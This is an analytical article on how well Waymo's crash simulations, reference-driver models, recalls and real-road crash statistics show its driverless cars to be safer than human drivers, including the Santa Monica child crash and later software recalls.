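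Waymo has also used a model of this kind to defend its conduct in a real crash. On January 23, 2026, one of its driverless cars hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the child had stepped out from behind a tall SUV and that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo said the difference demonstrated its system's safety benefit.

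The claim compares reactions from the same starting speed. With NIEON's braking, reacting about a quarter of a second earlier would account for the difference between 14 mph and 6 mph. A computer could plausibly react that much sooner, but the comparison doesn't show whether a careful human would have been travelling at 17 mph. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, noted in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) that it was drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. It opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough.

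Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on driverless-car safety for about 30 years, raised the same objection in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* He argued that models like NIEON measure what happens once the child is visible and don't account for whether the driver should already have slowed down. He also told Axios, for *Robot vs. human* (2026), that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the regulator, urged Waymo to release its video so that others could see what the child was doing before she emerged.

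Arithmetic supports Koopman's point. A car's braking distance grows with the square of its speed, so slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes the same distance as stopping from about 16 mph (17² − 6² = 253, and √253 ≈ 15.9). The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), places the crash in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph one. If the car had still been going 15 mph, and had reacted and braked in the same way, it would have stopped before reaching the child. The board had not determined the cause of the crash when it published that account in March.

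### A model that can slow down beforehand

Waymo has since introduced a successor to NIEON that could, in principle, address this objection. It developed ReD, short for Reference Driver, with Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, and the research appeared in *Nature Communications*. Waymo (2026) says that ReD can represent how a competent driver anticipates a risk and avoids the emergency altogether, and that it doesn't need people to mark the surprising moments by hand. Outside researchers can use the code for non-commercial purposes.

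*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, a 2025 preprint by Schumann, Engström and colleagues from the same collaboration, describes how this type of model works. The simulated driver judges distance and speed from how large another vehicle looks and how fast it appears to grow. It then predicts several ways the other vehicle might move, giving more weight to those that follow the rules of the road. If its current plan looks increasingly likely to end badly, surprise accumulates until it reaches a threshold, and the driver then searches for a new plan. The model limits this search because people can't consider many options in a second or two.

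Schumann and colleagues tuned the model by hand on two kinds of emergency, a car braking ahead and an oncoming car crossing into the driver's lane. They then tested it without further tuning on a car pulling out at an intersection. One version of the oncoming-car emergency was so confusing that most human volunteers in a driving simulator crashed. The model crashed in 82% of its runs. When the researchers let it consider ten times as many plans, the crash rate fell to 52%, so the strictness of this benchmark also depends on how many plans researchers let the model consider.

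In all three kinds of emergency, the driver had to respond to another vehicle doing something unexpected. The tests are therefore much stronger evidence about how well the model reproduces human reactions than about how much it would slow down beforehand on a street full of children.

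## Can crashes caused by humans show how safe a driverless car is?

Every crash in the Chandler set happened to human drivers. Replaying those crashes can show how many of them a driverless car would avoid, but not how many it would cause that a human wouldn't have had. A fleet's crash rate depends on both:

new rate = human rate × (1 − share avoided) + rate of new crashes

In a hypothetical example, human drivers have 1.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles and a driverless system avoids 90% of them, leaving 0.12. If the system also causes one fatal crash of a new kind per 100 million miles, its total is 1.12, only 7% below the human rate. With 1.08 new crashes, it would match the human rate. A replay of human crashes would show the same 90% reduction however many new crashes the system caused.

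The simulated Waymo Driver completed all 91 runs without starting a crash. But each run covers a short stretch of road with most of the traffic missing, and a fault that causes one death per 100 million miles would almost never appear in so little driving.

### Why the two roles don't give one avoidance rate

It is also unclear which number to use for the share of crashes avoided. Combining the 52 initiator and 39 responder simulations gives 84 crashes avoided out of 91, or 92%. But this counts 19 crashes twice, and how much each role matters depends on how many cars on the road are driverless.

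Take a crash between two cars, and let p be the fraction of all cars that are driverless. If driverless cars never start such a crash, and avoid 82% of those that others start, the fraction of these crashes that still happens is:

(1 − p) × (1 − 0.82p)

When 1% of cars are driverless, about 1.8% of the crashes disappear. When half are driverless, about 70% disappear. When every car is driverless, all of the crashes disappear, and the 82% no longer matters because there are no human drivers left to make the initiator's mistake.

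The pooled 92% comes closest to describing a single driverless car among human drivers, since an average driver can end up in either role. But it applies only if a human driving in the car's place would have been in the two roles in a ratio of 52 to 39. That ratio reflects how people drove in Chandler and which vehicles and roads Waymo's filters removed.

### What the researchers conceded, and what the public heard

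Scanlon and colleagues warn readers not to treat their results as a comprehensive estimate of the system's effect on safety, and say a driverless car may fail in different ways from a human. Other people may also misread what a driverless car is about to do, or behave differently around one, and so cause crashes unlike any in the police files. The human crash rate could change too, because few cars in the 2008–2017 crashes had automatic emergency braking.

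Waymo replies that the replay is one of several methods it uses. It also analyses hazards systematically, tests how its cars respond to hardware faults, and runs its software through billions of miles of simulated everyday driving. This is a fair defence of the study as research, but it doesn't help an outsider estimate the rate of new crashes, because the paper reports no such rate from the other methods.

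Waymo wrote in its announcement that the system "completely avoided or mitigated 100% of crashes" apart from those in which another vehicle hit it from behind. The 100% figure combines the two roles, counts mitigated crashes as successes and leaves out the three unchanged ones. Waymo also called the results early and "one of many indicators", but the post didn't mention crashes that a driverless car might cause. The Verge, a technology news site, went further in the headline of Hawkins's article about the study, which presented the simulations as a way to "prove" that Waymo's cars can prevent deaths. The researchers had claimed only to show "potential".

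Waymo also argued that replacing the human driver could improve safety because "94% of crashes involve human error". The figure comes from a federal survey of crashes between 2005 and 2007. Investigators looked for the "critical reason", the last failure in the chain of events before each crash, and assigned it to the driver in 94% of cases. The regulator cautioned that the critical reason is not necessarily the cause of a crash.

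Even where a human error caused a crash, a computer might make the same error. Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020), of the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, sorted more than 5,000 crashes by the type of mistake involved. They estimated that automated cars would prevent only about a third of them if the cars' only advantages were better perception and never being drunk, asleep or otherwise incapacitated. To prevent most of the rest, the cars would also have to put safety ahead of speed and convenience. The Chandler simulations are some evidence that Waymo's system does this, since it kept to the speed limit and waited for gaps in traffic. The simulations don't show how many errors of its own the system would add.

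### Failures that don't come from human crash records

Waymo's recalls give examples of such errors. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release in August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' behaviour. Cars that were stopped or stopping for a school bus then sometimes drove on because the software had calculated that they were in the bus's way. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and had replaced the software by mid-November.

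Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). The software update may not have fully fixed the problem, as Palyekar reported for Reuters that federal investigators were examining another Texas incident, in January 2026, in which Waymo cars passed a stopped school bus.

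Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, and Waymo considered how often they do so before deciding on the recall. But few people would pass a school bus out of courtesy, and human drivers don't all develop the same fault at once, as driverless cars can after a software update.

Two recalls in 2026 involved other hazards:

- **Floodwater.** In April an empty car detected water that might be too deep to cross on a 40 mph road, slowed down and carried on. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), and restricted where and when they could drive while it worked on a permanent fix.
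- **Freeway construction.** In April cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix on six occasions. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles, all of which had new software by the end of June.

The construction problem recurred, and California barred Waymo from its freeways from November 11, 2026, citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then filed two more recalls, one for driving in closed freeway lanes (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*).

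The three official filings show that the system makes dangerous mistakes that replaying Chandler's crashes could not have revealed. Waymo mentioned no injuries in them, so we can't tell from them how often such mistakes kill people.

### Could anyone else check the result?

Waymo staff wrote the 2021 study and built the simulator and the software under test. Outside engineers reconstructed the crashes, and a journal reviewed the paper. Reviewers can judge whether a method is sensible, but they can't normally rerun a company's private software.

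An independent team could reconstruct the crashes, because the Arizona agencies release their crash files on request, but it would need Waymo's help to simulate the Waymo Driver in them. Waymo isn't known to have released its reconstructions or simulator, and no outside group is known to have repeated the study.

### The record on real roads

Crash rates from real driving don't have this limitation, because they include every kind of crash, old or new. On its safety hub, a regularly updated web page, Waymo says its cars drove 271.3 million rider-only miles to June 2026 in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets in the same areas and reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse, and 82% fewer causing any injury.

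The 95% reduction represents 55 fewer serious crashes, which implies that Waymo had 3 where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain such a large gap, even though 3 is a small number. A 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from roughly 85% to 99%.

IIHS researchers made their own comparison of driverless and human crash rates in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Companies have had to report very minor contacts that most people would never report to the police, so the researchers read the crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. This was 68% lower than the rate for human drivers, which was 4.06 per million miles.

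Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, but that result is based on two crashes. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

This is the best outside check available, though it isn't fully independent of Waymo. Waymo supplied the mileage, and Teoh and Kidd had earlier worked with Waymo researchers to write guidelines for such comparisons.

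The choice of human benchmark also makes a large difference. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS use 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most and adds an allowance for injury crashes that people don't report. The IIHS figure has no such allowance and covers a wider area that includes Oakland.

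Waymo's injury rate on the hub is 0.67 per million miles across all its cities. Compared with the overall IIHS human rate of 1.49, that would be a reduction of 55% instead of 82%. This comparison understates Waymo's advantage because its count includes minor injuries that might never have been reported to the police. Waymo's rate is still lower against this much less favourable benchmark, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

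### Does the road record match the simulations?

The hub also breaks down injury crashes by type:

| Type of crash | Expected at human rates | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

In the Chandler simulations, Waymo's system avoided most intersection crashes and every pedestrian crash, but none of the three in which another driver hit it from behind. Studies of Waymo's crashes on real roads show a similar pattern. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes serious enough to injure someone or set off an airbag, and found that another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind in 48. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91%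 less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

A June 2026 crash in Scottsdale, Arizona, closely resembles one of the unchanged simulations. According to Waymo's report, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, an SUV approached a Waymo from behind at high speed while the Waymo was waiting at a red light, and struck its rear corner. The SUV's driver was seriously injured.

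Some rear-end crashes, however, are within the system's control. Understanding AI found a couple in which the Waymo may have braked needlessly, and at least one in which it had stopped in a no-stopping zone.

The similar pattern doesn't validate the 2021 simulations. Waymo has since changed its software many times, replaced the minivan with other vehicles and expanded far beyond Chandler, and most of the crashes on the hub are much less severe than the ones it simulated. Any cautious car that seldom causes crashes would also be involved mainly in collisions that other people cause, including many from behind. To test its simulations properly, Waymo would have to use them to predict a particular software version's crash rate and compare the prediction with that version's record on the road.

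### How many people have died?

At least two fatal crashes have involved a Waymo car with no human driver, and in both, someone else ran into it. The first happened in San Francisco on January 19, 2025, when a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. The second was in Tempe, Arizona, that September. According to Understanding AI, a Waymo was turning into a parking lot when a motorcyclist hit it from behind, and the impact threw the rider in front of another car.

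Waymo doesn't list deaths separately on its hub but includes them among crashes causing serious injury or worse. That category appears to contain only three crashes, so at most three were fatal. Waymo could have missed a death if it hadn't yet obtained the police report, and the figures exclude freeways.

At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths over Waymo's mileage. In the IIHS data, human drivers in Waymo's cities were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on surface streets, which would mean about six fatal crashes over the same mileage.

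Suppose Waymo's true total is two fatal crashes. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have two or fewer about 42% of the time if the expected number is three, and about 6% of the time if it is six. Neither result would meet the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. Waymo has now driven almost the 275 million miles that RAND calculated would be needed, but that figure assumed no deaths.

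Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven far enough to draw statistical conclusions about deaths. In the same answer on its hub, it still offers the Chandler study as another way to assess the technology's potential, though the study simulated software from February 2021, now more than five years old.

### What do the sceptics say?

Some objections concern access to the data. Boing Boing (2025) reported that AZ Family, an Arizona news outlet, tried to find out how often Waymo's cars were at fault in the state but found that many of the federal crash records were "heavily redacted". Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes it counted, but outsiders can't verify the mileage.

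Other objections concern what the comparison includes. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) pointed out that Waymo's cars stay on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues caution that beating it doesn't make a driverless service "safe". They also found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in their sample were empty, which left fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with airbag deployments have also fallen by 82%, which is a good answer for injuries in general.

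The exclusions are more troubling because they can remove the new kinds of crash that matter here. Understanding AI reports that in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in a traffic lane. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. The hub comparison leaves out this crash because it happened on a freeway and because nothing touched the Waymo. Police data on human drivers also omit vehicles that weren't hit, so the contact rule treats both sides alike, but it can still hide a danger that is more common with driverless cars.

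Finally, the hub combines data from every software version since the service began. The release with the school-bus fault was in wide use for about two months, and Waymo probably drove around 30 million miles in that time. If a release like that had doubled the rate of injury crashes, Waymo's overall reduction in those crashes to June 2026 would have been about 80% instead of 82%.
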